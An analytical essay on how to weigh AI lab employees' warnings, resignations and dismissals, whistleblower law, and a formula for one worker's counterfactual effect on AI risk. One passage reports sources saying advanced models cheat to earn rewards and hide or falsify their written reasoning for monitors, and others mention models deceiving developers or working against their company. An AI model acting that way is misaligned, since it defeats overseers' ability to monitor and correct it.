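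Hubinger probably risked little by stating the 10% figure, since Amodei had often warned of the same danger and taking it seriously is part of the company's identity. The admission about the plan was more awkward, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. It is also stronger evidence, because the head of alignment science ought to know whether his company has a plan for aligning superintelligence, while nobody can yet check his estimate of the chance of extinction.

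Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, also responded to Coxon, stressing that he was not speaking for the company. According to Nolan, he wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If he is right, equity has not made senior staff less worried than their juniors, though they probably hold more of it. But this may be because the most senior people are often those who joined first, when a company founded on concern about AI attracted mainly worried recruits. A survey of staff concern that recorded rank and joining date could test both Marks's claim and this explanation.

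Coxon had given up his Anthropic equity and Hubinger had kept his job, yet they agreed that AI might kill everyone. This suggests that resignations from Anthropic are better evidence of whether staff still think their work there is worthwhile than of how dangerous they think AI is. The comparison can't show that equity has no effect on beliefs, because Hubinger chose to reply, and colleagues who thought Coxon was exaggerating may have kept quiet.

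Amodei responded within days by publishing the essay that called for slower development. Hubinger then quoted its warning that "the speed of development is quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". After the share sale in November, Amodei said that rapid development and safety do not necessarily conflict, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026). He also promised that Anthropic would not speed up training and release until it was confident enough in its models' safety. That promise will be better evidence if Anthropic keeps it when doing so is expensive. Zarkesh's point about the abandoned commitment to pause is a reason not to assume that it will.

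OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also kept his job while criticising the AI race. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him as writing that an all-out race "seems absurd" to anyone who has grasped how much is at stake. He had also said that he wanted to prevent a race towards AI that people cannot monitor. The opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, Turner and Scorah, 2026) points out that two days later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which the company itself said was harder to monitor. Pachocki may have argued against the release and lost, or thought a delay would achieve nothing while rivals continued. The release is still stronger evidence of what OpenAI will do than his words are.

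### Anonymous concerns

In November 2026 more than two dozen people told Mills about debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, 2026). They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Employees also feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought the executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

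The sources were concerned because models learn through trial and error to earn rewards, and more capable models are better at earning them by cheating. Researchers had relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch cheating, but the sources said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the people monitoring them. An outside evaluator with enough access could test these claims, whereas the charge that executives are out of touch is a matter of opinion.

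Anonymity makes it easier for sources to be honest, because it protects them from retaliation, but it also makes it easier for them to exaggerate. Readers can't find out what equity the sources hold, whether they have seen the models themselves or whether ten of them belong to the same group of friends. Not all the sources worked for OpenAI or Anthropic. The companies' replies did not contradict the main complaint. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

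### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". A week later, the three published a letter denying that they had acted outside the mandates of their jobs, and Balesni wrote that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety before its near-term interests. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026).

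Korbak, Balesni and Wang gave different accounts of why OpenAI said it had dismissed them. Korbak was the technical contact for METR while it investigated the Hugging Face attack. He said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR, and he objected that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation, said the company had objected to his speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang, a programme manager, said the stated reason was that she had looked at an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. By her account, she opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes.

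The news site The Information had published a story on how well OpenAI could monitor Astra, and the researchers also denied leaking concerns about this to the site. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not give details or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI benefits from appearing to enforce its rules fairly, and people who lose their jobs benefit from appearing to have lost them for a good cause. Both accounts could be partly true, if the researchers broke a real rule and OpenAI enforced it more strictly because of whom they were talking to. OpenAI could support its version by showing an independent body the evidence and that it had dismissed other employees who broke the same rules but hadn't talked to safety organisations.

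A dismissal also does not show that an employee was willing to give up a job for their beliefs, because the employee did not choose to leave. Korbak, Wang and Balesni chose to publish their letter, which could make it harder for them to find other work, but they had already lost their jobs, which is what most employees are afraid of.

Even if OpenAI had good reasons, the dismissals could discourage other staff from speaking. A colleague who doesn't know which action led to a dismissal may avoid anything that might have caused it, including legitimate contact with an evaluator. The three wrote that OpenAI's messages about their dismissal were making current employees "afraid to speak", and Wang warned those employees that they "could be next, without being told why". Koch and co-authors treat the case as evidence that AI companies can't police themselves. They help whistleblowers for a living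 or have worked inside a lab, so they have a stake too. Their argument relies partly on the fact that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack only after Hugging Face had announced the breach.

### What staff are free to say

Fear of retaliation affected who signed a June 2024 public warning by name. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024) argued that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight and that confidentiality agreements prevent staff from raising concerns publicly. Six of the eight former employees who signed gave their names, but only one of the five current employees did. That person worked at Google DeepMind, and the four who stayed anonymous worked at OpenAI.

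The signatories asked companies to accept four principles. Companies would not use agreements or the threat of lost equity to prevent criticism about risks. They would let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a qualified independent organisation. They would support open criticism as long as it protected trade secrets. And they would not punish employees who publicly disclosed confidential information about risks after other methods had failed.

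The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not meet their demands because these laws mainly protect people who report illegal activity, and many of the risks from AI were not yet regulated. The laws might therefore not protect a researcher who warned that a legal training run could end in disaster.

California has since partly closed this gap. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects employees who reasonably believe that a developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report this to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or their superiors even if the company has broken no law. But the Act covers only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents, so Coxon, who trained models, would probably not have qualified. It also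 doesn't give employees a general right to publish warnings on social media or pass documents to a private evaluator.

The European Union's whistleblower directive now covers breaches of the EU's AI Act. It protects a broader group of workers, including former employees, but only when they report breaches of the law. In the US Congress, the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would federally protect people who report AI dangers as well as violations. Kokotajlo thinks even a simple statement that employees may legally warn the government would help, because his own greatest fear was accidentally breaking the law.

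None of these rules removes every reason for silence. An employee may worry about promotion, friendships or the next job, and confidentiality agreements can still cover the details that would make a warning convincing, as Sharma's did. Silence is therefore poor evidence that staff approve of what their company is doing. Suppose 98% of contented employees say nothing in public, and so do 90% of alarmed ones. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.09, so one employee's silence raises a listener's belief that the employee is contented from 50% to only 52%. If a contract forces both groups to keep quiet, silence is not evidence either way.

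William Saunders, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, resigned in February 2024 and answered "no comment" when someone asked him why. In June, after OpenAI had begun releasing former employees from their non-disparagement agreements, he signed the Right to Warn letter under his own name. An outsider might have taken his earlier answer to mean that he had no complaints.

### Who leaves, and who speaks afterwards

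The public hears about a resignation when someone chooses to announce it and journalists find it interesting. Suppose each of a company's 1,000 employees has a 0.3% chance of resigning in protest in a given year if the company is careful, and a 0.9% chance if it is reckless. A careful company would have at least one such resignation in 95% of years, and a reckless one would have at least one almost every year. News that somebody has resigned in protest is therefore only about 1.05 times as likely if the company is reckless as if it is careful.

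The number of resignations is much more informative. If employees decided independently, nine resignations in one year would be about 50 times as likely at the reckless company as at the careful one. But employees influence one another. Benton had already left when Coxon resigned, but Coxon's resignation led him to write his public explanation when he did, so two warnings in one week partly resulted from a single event.

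A low number of resignations is also hard to interpret. Zarkesh writes that few people leave Anthropic. Employees may stay because they think the company is behaving well, or because they would forfeit unvested shares if they left.

Former staff also keep some interests and acquire others. Fortune (2026) interviewed Ho, a former OpenAI researcher, in July, when he had just started a company and still held OpenAI equity that he could not yet sell. He called the equity a "huge proportion of my net worth" and was stressed about what would happen to it.

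Other former insiders gain from being alarmed. Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, a non-profit organisation known for its forecasts of superintelligent AI, so his reputation depends partly on the danger turning out to be real. Coxon's resignation post had more than 115 million views within days. Such attention can lead to book contracts, jobs and influence, whether or not the person wanted them. The original sacrifice is still evidence of sincerity, but later warnings may involve no sacrifice and may even be rewarded. Listeners therefore shouldn't treat each one as a new statement against interest.

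A better measure would be the share of a whole team that leaves, including those who say nothing. Kokotajlo said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had focused on the long-term risks of superpowerful AI had left within several months. One of them was Jan Leike, who had led the team working on how to control such systems. OpenAI then dissolved the team. Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Fortune (2025).

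So many departures are harder to dismiss than one resignation, but the estimate comes from a critic of the company, and people leave jobs for many reasons. Interpreting it requires knowing what share of OpenAI's capabilities staff left over the same months. If they left at the same rate as the safety staff, the cause was probably something that affected the whole company, such as the turmoil after the board briefly removed Altman in November 2023 or better offers from competitors. If a much smaller share left, the safety staff probably had reasons of their own.

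## How one worker's effect can be defined and measured

A worker's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happens if they take a job and what happens if they turn it down. An employee who says "my job makes AI safer" is making a claim about this difference. Someone can do excellent safety work and have a counterfactual effect close to zero, if the next candidate would have done it just as well. Similarly, whether OpenAI became more dangerous when so many of its safety staff left depends on how much risk they had been removing and on who took over their work.

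### A formula for the net effect

A simple formula for the risk that a person removes by taking a job is:

net effect = S(1 − rq) − A(1 − ra) − L

S is the risk that the person's work removes. A is the risk it adds by speeding up AI development, as reinforcement learning from human feedback arguably did. If the person declines the job, the company fills the post anyway with probability r. The replacement then removes a share q of S and adds a share a of A. L is the harm from legitimacy that the person lends the company and a replacement would not have lent. A respected researcher's name may reassure recruits, customers and lawmakers, and so help a company do things it shouldn't.

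With this person in the post, risk falls by S − A − L. Without them, it falls on average by r(qS − aA), because a replacement arrives with probability r. The net effect is the first amount minus the second.

Take a safety researcher for whom, in arbitrary units, S = 10, A = 6 and L = 1. The company would probably fill the post (r = 0.9) with someone who does 80% as much for safety (q = 0.8) and speeds up development just as much (a = 1). Then:

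10 × (1 − 0.72) − 6 × (1 − 0.9) − 1 = 2.8 − 0.6 − 1 = +1.2

The researcher reduces risk, but by much less than the 10 units that a description of the work would suggest. If L is 3 instead of 1, the result is −0.8, which means the researcher increases risk. L is also the hardest quantity to observe, because it depends on what other people would have thought of the company if the researcher had never joined.

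The table shows how far each quantity would have to move, with the others unchanged, to bring the net effect to zero.

| Quantity | Value in the example | Value at which the net effect is zero |
|---|---|---|
| S, risk removed | 10 | 5.7 |
| A, risk added | 6 | 18 |
| r, chance of a replacement | 0.9 | none |
| q, replacement's share of S | 0.8 | 0.93 |
| a, replacement's share of A | 1 | 0.78 |
| L, harm from legitimacy | 1 | 2.2 |

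The harm from faster development could nearly triple without changing the answer, because the replacement would probably have caused the same harm. But a slightly better replacement would remove the whole benefit. If the company were certain to find a replacement who did exactly the same work, S and A would cancel out, leaving only −L.

A positive result doesn't show that the person has chosen the right job. The formula compares taking the job with doing nothing that affects AI risk, which few people who could work on AI safety would choose. If the researcher could instead take a university post worth +1.5, choosing the company at +1.2 leaves the world 0.3 units riskier than the university post would, so they should work elsewhere even though their work at the company reduces risk. 80,000 Hours' *The replaceability effect*, an early post on working in unethical industries, calls this comparison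 with one's other options "pretty obvious", but people who defend their job by pointing to its benefits can easily leave it out. Much of the dispute over whether to join AI companies is about which of these quantities is large.

### Would someone else have done the job?

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), the philosopher William MacAskill explains the argument from replaceability with the example of Sophie, a graduate who could become a doctor for a charity and save ten lives a week. Charity jobs are competitive, so if she declined, a slightly less efficient doctor would take the post and save nine. The difference Sophie makes is therefore one life a week.

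MacAskill applied the same reasoning to jobs that do harm. If Sophie turns down a job as an engineer at a petrochemical company, someone else will take it and the company's carbon dioxide emissions will stay about the same. If she takes it, emissions might even be lower than if the job went to someone who didn't care about the climate. MacAskill's historical example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately made them less efficient than another manager would have, and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews. MacAskill did not extend the argument to jobs such as contract killing.

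The paper mainly defends taking a well-paid job in order to give the money away, on the grounds that a replacement would rarely donate much. That reasoning is weaker at Anthropic, where about half the staff take part in the company's donation programme and a replacement might well do the same.

80,000 Hours once promoted the replaceability argument and later apologised for having sometimes overstated it. Its *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) notes that an employer may find nobody else suitable at the same salary, and that the best candidate may be much better than the next. Either would greatly change Sophie's effect. If the charity had only an even chance of filling her post without her, she would save an average of 5.5 extra lives a week instead of one.

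80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014) explains that one person entering an industry adds between zero and one job to it. The extra applicant pushes wages down very slightly, so employers create slightly more jobs and some other workers leave for different industries. The number of jobs added is d/(d + s), where d measures how strongly employers' hiring responds to wages and s measures how strongly workers' willingness to do the job responds. When the two responses are equal, the entrant adds half a job.

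The post estimates that a new medical student adds almost nothing to the number of doctors in training, because places are limited, and that a new banker adds less than half a job. A new recruit at GiveWell, a charity evaluator that has struggled to find suitable staff, adds close to one job. The number of jobs added corresponds to 1 − r in the formula. An AI company's safety team with a fixed number of posts and many good applicants would resemble the medical school, whereas a team that hires everyone who meets its standard would resemble GiveWell. A company's recruiters can tell which kind of team it has, but outsiders usually can't.

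The formula also leaves out what happens to the person who didn't get the job. They take another post, displacing someone who takes a third, and so on. In *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, Todd (2012) called this chain the "Iteration Effect". Suppose the runner-up for the safety researcher's post, if not hired, does university research that removes one unit of risk. This adds 0.9 × 1 to the researcher's net effect, raising it from 1.2 to 2.1. But if the runner-up joins a capabilities team and adds two units of risk, the net effect falls from 1.2 to −0.6.

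Evidence from Germany suggests that experienced workers are harder to replace than the example of Sophie implies. In *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024) studied firms after 34,000 unexpected deaths of employees. On average, the firms paid the remaining workers more and kept more of them, and the pay rises went mainly to people in the same occupation as the worker who died. Firms that could easily hire an equivalent worker from outside would have had no reason to pay more to keep the ones they had. An earlier version of the paper, by Jäger and Heining, found that when a highly skilled or specialised worker died, colleagues in other occupations earned less, presumably because they were less productive without that worker.

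Employees who leave already know their employer's systems and colleagues. An AI company may therefore find it harder to replace a security engineer who quits after three years than one who turns down an offer, so q can be lower for the decision to leave than for the decision to join. Shared values raise q for new recruits. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values*, a post on a forum about doing good effectively, argues that the next-best candidate will usually have similar values and skills. This seems likely at a company that attracts people who worry about AI.

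### Responsibility and self-interest

Even if someone else would certainly have done the same harm, the person who does it may still be responsible. *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover 2003), the Polish translation of a philosophical essay from the 1970s, begins with a scientist who works on chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if the country did no such research, but says, truthfully, that someone else would otherwise do the same work. 80,000 Hours objects to this kind of defence by pointing out that if a hitman is about to shoot someone, it is still wrong for another person to shoot the victim a moment earlier, even though the victim would have died anyway. The formula measures how much risk changes, so a result of zero doesn't excuse a harmful act.

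The scientist's defence also assumes that other people's choices stay the same. Pomona College's course notes on Glover's essay, *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), discuss what Glover called spirals, in which an act that seems to make no difference has a growing effect through other people's reactions. If one respected researcher's refusal leads the second and third candidates to refuse as well, r is lower than one would estimate from the number of applicants.

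People also have an interest in what they conclude about replaceability. The essay *If I don't do it somebody else will*, from Butterflies and Wheels, observes that we mostly hear this argument from people who stand to gain from the dubious act or lose by refusing. A blog post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre on MacAskill's argument says that people can feel wholly responsible for the good they do but feel they share responsibility for the harm with many others.

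In the formula, this means choosing a low q, which assumes that nobody else would do the good, and a high a, which assumes that anyone would do the harm. If the safety researcher in the example sets q at 0.5 instead of 0.8, the net effect rises from 1.2 to 3.9. Someone with millions of dollars in unvested shares has a strong reason to believe the lower value, though it might be correct, since a worried researcher may well do better safety work than the replacement while speeding up development by the same amount.

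### How other fields isolate one person's effect

Measuring a person's effect without relying on their own estimate is difficult because talented people tend to work in good teams. If a star scientist's colleagues publish a lot, the star may have inspired them, or may have chosen colleagues who would have published as much anyway. Economists have avoided this problem by studying events that remove a person for reasons unrelated to the team's performance.

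Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, used the sudden deaths of 112 eminent life scientists at American institutions to measure how losing such a colleague affects coauthors' output. They started with about 10,000 leading scientists and selected those who died between 1979 and 2003, at 67 or younger and while still active in research. They then excluded 136 whose deaths their colleagues could have anticipated. The remaining 112 had an average of 47 coauthors each. For each coauthor, the economists found a similar scientist who had worked with an eminent scientist who didn't die, and compared how the two scientists' output changed. This comparison, called difference in differences, removes changes that would have happened anyway, such as the usual decline in output late in a career.

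After a star scientist died, their coauthors' quality-adjusted output of papers fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover. Output fell more among coauthors who worked on similar topics. It fell no more among coauthors of stars who were well connected to government funders, so the stars seem to have contributed ideas and not just access to money. *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity* (Si and Wang, 2026) also used scientists' deaths and found that high-quality output fell significantly only among collaborators who were intellectually close to the scientist who died.

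A scientist's death can reduce the output of close colleagues without reducing the output of the field. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared 3,076 small research fields that had lost a star scientist with 31,142 similar fields. It covered 452 deaths, including some after long illnesses. Papers by the star's collaborators fell by 20.7%, but papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%, and these newcomers' papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. Because collaborators had written only about a tenth of the papers, the total rose by about 5%, though that increase could have been chance. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge the star.

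A study that looked only at collaborators would have missed the newcomers. Similarly, if a dominant AI safety researcher left, their old team might slow down, but other people might be able to pursue ideas the researcher had discouraged. The economists warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure, and a field of a few AI companies with secret models and huge computing budgets is very different from academic biology.

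Another approach is to follow people who change employers. *Managing with Style* (Bertrand and Schoar, 2003) tracked just over 500 top executives across about 600 large American firms. Each executive had spent at least three years at each of two or more firms. The economists first predicted each firm's decisions from its own average, the year and measures such as its size. They then added a term for each executive, to see whether, for example, a firm bought more companies than usual when it was run by someone who had also done so elsewhere. Adding these terms raised the share of variation explained, by more than four percentage points on average. For the number of companies bought, the share rose from 25% to 36%.

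Bertrand and Schoar did not present this as the effect of executives on firms, because boards do not choose executives at random. A board that has already decided to expand may hire someone known for expansion. Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial "style"*, tried to repeat the study and mostly found weaker results. When they randomly reassigned the executives in the data to firms where they had never worked, the results were about as strong as with the real data, so the method had apparently been picking up noise rather than executives' "style". Moves within one company aren't random either. *Managers and Productivity in Retail* finds that store managers move, on average, from less productive stores to more productive ones.

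Studying temporary absences avoids the problem that workers and firms choose each other, because the same person works for the same firm before and after the absence. In *Do CEOs Matter?*, Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020) used data on 12,753 Danish firms from 1996 to 2012 to compare firms' results while their chief executive was in hospital with their results at other times. Chief executives had a significant effect on profits and investment, but the hospitalisation of other senior executives had no similar effect on performance. Company-wide results are therefore unlikely to reveal the absence of one safety researcher.

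Random assignment is the cleanest method. In *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?*, Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2025) repeatedly assigned managers at random to different teams in a laboratory. They defined good managers as those whose teams consistently did better than the members' individual skills predicted. An earlier version of the study, *How Do You Find a Good Manager?* (Said, Deming and Bhalotra, 2024), reported that good managers had about twice as much effect on a team as good workers. People who volunteered to be in charge did worse than managers chosen by lottery, partly because they were overconfident. People who seek influential safety jobs may likewise overestimate how much better they are than the next-best candidate.

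### Unplanned absences

An AI company could use absences as the Danish study did, but measure a safety team's work instead of the company's profits. When a team member suddenly falls ill, researchers would compare the team's work before, during and after the absence with that of similar teams over the same weeks. Suppose the team normally completes 80% of its planned tests before a model's release but only 68% while a member is away. If similar teams fell from 80% to 76% because a launch was close, the absence accounts for 8 of the 12 percentage points lost.

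The study would need the dates of absences and detailed records of tests, reported faults and repairs. The company has all of this information, but would have to withhold the medical reasons for the absences from the researchers. Studying resignations instead of absences would not work, because people may resign over the same decisions that later make the team less effective.

Illness isn't completely random either, since people may fall ill from overwork just before a launch, when tests are already slipping. Colleagues may work late to cover for someone who will be back in three weeks, which would make that person look less important than they are. Or they may put off work that only that person can do, which would make the person look more important than they are unless the researchers kept measuring after their return. A short absence also doesn't show what a permanent replacement would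 have achieved.

### Accepted and narrowly declined candidates

Hiring records could provide better evidence about replacements. A panel study could compare the work and beliefs of narrowly rejected applicants with those of new employees. For example, if a company hires applicants who score 70 or more, researchers would compare how much people who scored 69 and 71 contributed to safety, inside and outside the company, over several years. That would help to show whether a job worth +1.2 has an alternative worth +1.5.

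The same records would help researchers estimate r and q. If the first choices for 50 posts turned down their offers and the company filled 45 of those posts within six months, r is about 0.9 for posts of that kind. To estimate q, researchers could compare the work of these second choices with that of first choices in similar posts.

Companies hold the records of scores and offers, and rejected candidates would have to agree to share what they did next. A recruiter who likes a candidate may raise a score from 69 to 71 to get them past the cutoff, and the groups above and below it would then differ in the qualities the recruiter noticed. Many rejected candidates will join a rival lab, so the study would be comparing one AI company with another. Much of their work there will be secret, which could make people in universities look more productive because they publish. First-choice candidates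 may also turn down offers from badly run teams, where any replacement would struggle.

### Decision logs with predictions

Before a decision, a safety employee could record how likely the company is to delay a release or fix a fault if they take part and if they do not. An outside body would keep the dated entries so that nobody could change them afterwards. The employee would also predict the outcomes of decisions they will take no part in, to show whether they understand how the company acts without them.

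Suppose an employee predicts that, without their involvement, the company would delay 20% of a certain kind of release. The company delays 60% of the releases they work on, so they claim credit for the difference of 40 percentage points. But the company also delays 50% of similar releases they don't work on. The employee underestimated the company's caution, and their effect was closer to 10 points. Even that may be too high if they tended to work on the most worrying releases, which the company was more likely to delay anyway. Assigning reviewers to releases by lottery, as Weidmann and colleagues assigned managers to teams, would solve this problem.

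Such a log needs meeting minutes and drafts of release decisions as well as the predictions. Companies hold these documents and would probably show them only to someone bound by confidentiality, such as an embedded evaluator (a member of an outside organisation who has access inside the company). Employees who want to look influential may predict that the company will behave recklessly without them. Managers who know about the log may also start behaving more carefully.

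Even with better data, adding up the counterfactual effects of employees who share a decision doesn't give the effect of the team. If it takes three objections to stop a release and exactly three people object, the release would have gone ahead if any one of them had not objected. Each person's effect is then one stopped release, and the effects add up to three, although only one release was stopped. If three people object but a single objection would have been enough, each person's effect is zero, although together they stopped the release.

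### Blind grading of safety work

Graders who don't know who did a piece of work can compare an employee with a possible replacement more fairly than the employee can. For example, an outside body could plant 20 faults in a test model and give the employee and the runner-up for the job the same tools and time to find them. If the employee finds 14 and the runner-up finds 12, q is about 0.86 (12/14) for that task.

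If the runner-up found one more fault, q would rise to 0.93, which would remove nearly all the net benefit in the worked example. A difference of one fault in 20 could easily be luck, so it could take many such tests to decide whether a particular person reduces risk, even if q were the only uncertain quantity.

The graders would need the work itself and an agreed scale for judging it. For real reports rather than planted faults, they would also need confidential details of the models, which only the company can provide. Graders may recognise authors by their methods, or prefer work that shares their own assumptions about what makes AI dangerous. An employee may have had months to learn tools that the runner-up is using for the first time. Grading also measures only the quality of the work, and even an excellent report does not remove any risk if nobody acts on it.

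None of these four designs measures L, the harm from legitimacy. An outside researcher could estimate part of it by randomly assigning job applicants or lawmakers' staff to read one of two descriptions of a company, identical except that one mentions a respected safety researcher who works there. The difference in responses would show how much the mention increased people's willingness to join the company or leave it unregulated. Estimating how much risk that change in attitude adds would still be guesswork.

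### Why catastrophe itself cannot be the measure

Catastrophes are too rare for researchers to measure one employee's effect by counting how many happen with and without that person in the job. Suppose the risk is 1% a year, and one employee's work reduces it by a thousandth, to 0.999%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 1.5 billion years of observation with the employee and as many without. Even if the employee halved the risk, they would need nearly 5,000 years of each. Some catastrophes, such as human extinction, can also happen only once, so researchers could not measure their frequency this way.

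Even ordinary outcomes are hard to measure in small teams. If a team completes an average of 20 safety checks a month, and the number typically varies by about five, detecting a fall of two checks a month would take about 98 months of data with the person and 98 without. That is about 16 years, and the team would have changed completely long before then. Researchers could get the same amount of data by pooling about a hundred month-long absences across companies, a number similar to the 112 sudden deaths in the first study of star scientists. But this would measure the average effect of people in such posts, not the effect of any one person.

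Researchers therefore have to use intermediate outcomes, such as how many serious faults a team finds before release, how soon the company repairs them, and whether a bad test result changes a decision. Doctors similarly measure blood pressure instead of waiting for strokes, but they know from large trials that lowering blood pressure prevents strokes. No trials link the number of repaired faults to the chance of an AI catastrophe, so researchers have to rely on a theory of how a catastrophe would happen. For example, closing security gaps matters a great deal if the expected cause is a criminal stealing a model's weights, but may matter little if it is a model deceiving its developers.

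Intermediate outcomes are also easier to manipulate than catastrophes. A team that knows researchers are counting faults can report more trivial ones. The researchers would therefore need to define a serious fault before the study starts and have people outside the team classify the faults.

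## The dispute over joining, staying and quitting

People deciding whether to join, stay at or leave an AI company can't wait for studies like these. They have to guess how much risk the job removes, how much it speeds up AI development and how much their reputation helps the company, and their advisers disagree about all three. Some advisers also object to weighing these effects at all, because they think it is wrong to help build something that could kill everyone, even if the net effect of helping is good. Advisers have interests too. Some have worked for AI companies or take money from people connected with them, and others have made careers out of warning about the danger.

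### Which jobs might be worth doing

80,000 Hours believes that a job at a frontier AI company is the best option for some of its readers, but that some of these jobs may be extremely harmful. It favours work on alignment research, release policies and the security of model weights, and argues that people in these jobs can reduce risk even if the company as a whole increases it. It advises readers to avoid almost all other jobs, including sales, fundraising and work on more powerful models, unless they trust the company's leaders enough to "feel awesome" about helping them.

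Anyone who admires Anthropic could use that exception to justify any job there. 80,000 Hours suggests judging a company's intentions by costly evidence, such as large expenditures, rather than by what its staff believe. It points out that most employees who praise their company's mission are honest, but that they work there partly because they already believed in it.

Some of the guide's evidence about the companies is out of date. It says that Anthropic's 2023 responsible scaling policy, which set out the safeguards a model would need as it became more capable, prompted OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar policies. Anthropic has since dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Someone who joined because the policy seemed to bind the company would have to reconsider, but an engineer who protects model weights has much the same reason to stay as before.

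80,000 Hours has an indirect tie to Anthropic. Its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. The guide discloses this in a footnote. Its advice is harsher on the companies than the tie would suggest, since it warns readers against most of the jobs they offer. But the 80,000 Hours job board also advertises vacancies at these companies, and has included engineering and support posts that, by the guide's own reasoning, mainly help the company succeed.

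### How much one more worker speeds up AI

80,000 Hours has run three surveys of people it considers experts. For one of them, *Anonymous advice*, it asked 22 people whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take a job that makes AI more capable, and published the 11 replies in full. The replies ranged from advice that people early in their careers should probably take such a job to a flat rule against advancing capabilities.

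One respondent argued that one more worker adds little to AI progress. About 6,000 authors attended the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021, so another person would enlarge the field by only a six-thousandth, and the skills that person gains may do more for safety later. But one person's contribution to safety is also a small fraction, and the two have to be compared. If there were 600 safety researchers, one more would enlarge their field by a six-hundredth, ten times the proportional increase. An engineer on a frontier company's main training team also probably speeds up AI far more than the average conference author.

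Another respondent thought that the harm from speeding up AI outweighs all such benefits. The respondent's example was a safety problem that would take 20 years to solve without human-level AI to study, or 10 years with it. If humanity has only five years after such AI arrives before someone destroys the world with it, researchers can solve half the problem in that time. They would have to solve the other half beforehand, which takes 10 years. If faster progress brings human-level AI in seven years instead of 10, three years of that earlier work will be left undone.

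The example depends on researchers being able to do useful work before the dangerous systems exist. Another respondent argued that some capabilities work allows new kinds of safety research, and that spending more on large models now could give the world more time to study systems just short of human level. The respondent worried most about work on the bottlenecks to human-level AI, such as making it cheaper to train large models that understand the world. By that standard, publishing a method that halves training costs would matter a lot, but fine-tuning a model for a hospital might matter little, even though it also counts as capabilities work.

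80,000 Hours gives a related reason why slowing down might not help. If companies pause while the supply of chips keeps growing, progress could be much faster when they resume, and society would have less time to adapt. This argument, known as the hardware overhang, is weaker if chip production depends on AI progress. Companies buy chips because they expect to sell better models, so a long pause would probably reduce their orders. Researchers could test this by checking whether chip orders fall when a major model is delayed.

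Some people accept that their work does harm but say that someone else would do it anyway. 80,000 Hours replies that a job offer is evidence that the company expects this candidate to do the work better than the next one, which would mean more harm if the work is harmful. It adds that high salaries and fast hiring suggest these companies are short of talent. In the net-effect formula, this means that a, the share of the speed-up that a replacement would also cause, is below 1. The same reasoning implies that good safety researchers are harder to replace, so anyone who uses it has to lower q as well.

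The 11 replies to 80,000 Hours show what informed people disagreed about, but not how common each view was, because 80,000 Hours chose whom to ask and half of those people did not reply. Respondents were anonymous, which allowed them to criticise employers and friends. But it also means readers cannot tell whether a respondent who recommended working at an AI company had shares in one, or whether a respondent who opposed it worked for a group campaigning against the companies.

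### Ten people inside a careless company

The strongest argument for working at an AI company may apply to the least careful ones. Shlegeris (2025), in *Ten people on the inside*, imagines a company that talks about AI risk but doesn't take seriously the possibility that its own models will work against it, although ten of its employees do. These employees have little political influence, so they can only do things that cause the company less trouble than firing them would. They might gather evidence of danger, monitor how colleagues use the models, and carry out alignment research with perhaps 3% of the company's computing power. Shlegeris thinks ten very thoughtful people in this position could substantially reduce the risk.

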